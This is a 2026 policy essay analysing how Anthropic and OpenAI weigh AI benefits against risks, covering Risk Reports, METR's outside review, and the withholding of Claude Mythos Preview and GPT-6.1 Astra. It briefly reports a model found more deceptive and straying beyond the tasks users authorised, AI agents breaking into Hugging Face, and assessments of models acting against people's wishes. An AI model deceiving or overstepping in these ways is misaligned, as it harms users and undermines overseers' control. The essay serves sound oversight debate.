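Three of the four risk ratings rose, but Anthropic's conclusion stayed the same, which may be correct. The company thought its arguments would probably still have supported "very low" for sabotage, and chose the higher rating out of caution after incidents during cybersecurity tests. The benefits may also have grown. But Anthropic has not said what level of risk would change its conclusion, so nobody can tell how close it came to that level. It acknowledged only that the conclusion could change as its systems become more capable.

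Neither report is known to have changed a decision. The February edition was the first, so it had no earlier decisions to review. In August, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", an internal model that was somewhat stronger than its best public one and that it had no plans to release. This may not be a sign of restraint, because the company told Axios that it routinely trains experimental models it does not intend to sell (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

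In a separate annual account of its public benefits, Anthropic (2026) reports that the World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. It also reports that security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws. These figures come closer to measuring real benefits than a discount does, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Infosecurity Magazine, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), cites a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The reviewers counted 217 flaws that Anthropic had marked as fixed and 4,866 more that it had reported to the software's maintainers.

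### Who checks the comparison

A developer that earns money from deploying models has an interest in finding that deployment is worthwhile. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz responds to the August conclusion with "They would think that" and adds that the company cannot be objective about it. The financial stakes became clearer in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The day before the sale, critics published a statement about the risks the company takes. By November 24, it had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

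Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and, according to its *Public Benefit Report*, must balance shareholders' financial interests with the public's. This restriction is weaker than the one OpenAI accepted in 2025, which requires its directors to ignore shareholders' interests on questions of safety. Neither restriction requires someone outside the company to judge the value of the benefits.

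Outside reviewers could examine the benefits, but the policy does not direct them to. They must address whether a Risk Report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with its key claims, how Anthropic could reduce the risks further, and whether its redactions are reasonable. A reviewer could treat the risk-benefit determination as a key claim and dispute it, but the policy does not require this. It asks for reviewers with expertise in dangerous capabilities, not in public health or economics.

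Full review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not asked by August. Anthropic nevertheless engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers one section on risk and is based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the same assessment, although Claude belongs to the model family that Anthropic was assessing.

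Risk assessments also depend on the company's judgment. METR found that Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). But METR could identify that weakness because Anthropic had described its evidence. The claimed benefits are much harder to criticise in this way because so few rest on a stated measurement.

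Even so, the Risk Reports do not look much like an attempt to use benefits as cover. They discuss risks at far greater length than benefits, and they disclose embarrassing failures. In August, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had run some contractors' traffic without its biological filters for almost a year. According to Mowshowitz, this affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the reports but came to value them because the company revealed so much that it could have kept private.

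### Two models held back

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model so they could secure their own software. About two months later it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

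Benefits clearly influenced this decision. Anthropic could have withheld the model from everyone, but it gave access to users who stood to gain a great deal and were unlikely to attack anyone. A rule requiring only that benefits exceed harms could have allowed a general release without making the company consider this safer alternative.

The evidence suggests that Anthropic was right to treat attackers and defenders differently. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Attackers need to exploit flaws, while defenders mainly need to find and fix them.

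However, the policy's formal weighing does not explain Anthropic's most conspicuous act of restraint before November. That restraint concerned hacking, which is not among the four dangers the policy requires the company to weigh. GovAI noticed that the 2026 rewrite had removed earlier references to cyber operations. For the release, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed a different danger, that the model might itself act against people's wishes. Anthropic rated that risk as very low, though higher than before.

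Anthropic later cited its handling of Mythos Preview as one of the benefits of being a leading developer, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the August report. The flaws that defenders fixed are a real benefit, and so is a good example that competitors follow, but the harm that Anthropic avoided by restricting its own model is not a benefit. If a company builds a model that could do 50 units of harm and restricts it so that it does only 10, the remaining risk is 10 units. Counting the other 40 as a benefit would give the company more credit for building more dangerous models.

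OpenAI's decision five months later looks more like applying a fixed standard. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

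None of the reported reasons concerned benefits. OpenAI does not seem to have argued that GPT-6.1 Astra was useful enough to make up for its failings, though a rule that only weighed benefits against risks would have allowed that argument. Customers also lost little because of the standard, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A limit is much easier to respect when a company can fix the problem in weeks, so this case does not show what OpenAI would do if meeting its standard took two years.

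Both companies also had selfish reasons for caution. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another incident would have hurt the company. Anthropic has long worried about competitors copying its models by collecting their answers, which is harder when few people have access. The two decisions show that commercial developers sometimes hold models back, but they are poor evidence about which kind of written rule leads developers to do so.

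### Can one company's limit make the world safer?

Karnofsky and Anthropic defend the new policy by arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit". The appeal to public benefit is used to justify loosening a safety promise, as people who fear dilution predict. But most of the argument is about risk, and that part could be correct even if AI had no benefits.

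Suppose a careless developer's models pose 20 units of risk a year and a careful developer's pose 2. If the careful developer continues, the careless one copies some of its safeguards, which lowers the careless developer's risk to 17 and makes the total 19. If the careful developer stops, the total is 20, so stopping makes the world slightly more dangerous.

The result depends on how the careless developer responds. If competition makes it hurry and adds 3 to its risk, the total with both companies in the race is 22, and stopping is safer. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic's success is pushing OpenAI in particular to move faster. Anthropic accepts that it may speed up the industry, because others copy its models, use them to build their own, and learn from its research. In February it called these effects hard to quantify and a meaningful caveat to its low risk ratings. Its conclusion about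 benefits and risks depends heavily on how large they are.

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deceive itself. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold triggered a ruinous pause, staff would be tempted to conclude that it had not. This is a problem for any safety floor that a company applies to itself, because the people who estimate the risk work for the company that a high estimate would hurt. It is less of a problem when an outside body makes the estimate.

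In a GovAI post that gives their own views, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed both sides of Anthropic's decision to drop its implied promise to pause. Their first reaction was negative, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argued that breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a report that admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead will cause much less alarm. They also thought a real pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious.

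They became more positive after considering Anthropic's options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks and plans, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also credited Anthropic for leaving its existing safeguards in place.

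Their approval is qualified, because they worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. They also write that, as things stand, Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". They think it could have bound itself more tightly without giving up much, for example by setting a minimum budget for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of its most capable models.

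Mowshowitz gives more weight to the broken promise, because many people had relied on it when making important decisions. The harm extends beyond Anthropic. If companies can withdraw a safety promise when it becomes burdensome, governments and competitors have less reason to believe later ones, including the promises to delay that depend on what competitors do.

The argument about competition is also an argument for laws, since a limit that binds every developer puts none of them at a disadvantage. According to GovAI, Karnofsky replies that sufficient regulation looks unlikely. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic should then campaign harder for it. In its August report, Anthropic counted as benefits its support for safety laws and its opposition to a federal law that would override state ones. Two months later, Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked bill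 drafted by the company would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. An outside reviewer of the benefits could have asked Anthropic to reconcile the bill with its stated opposition to overriding state laws.
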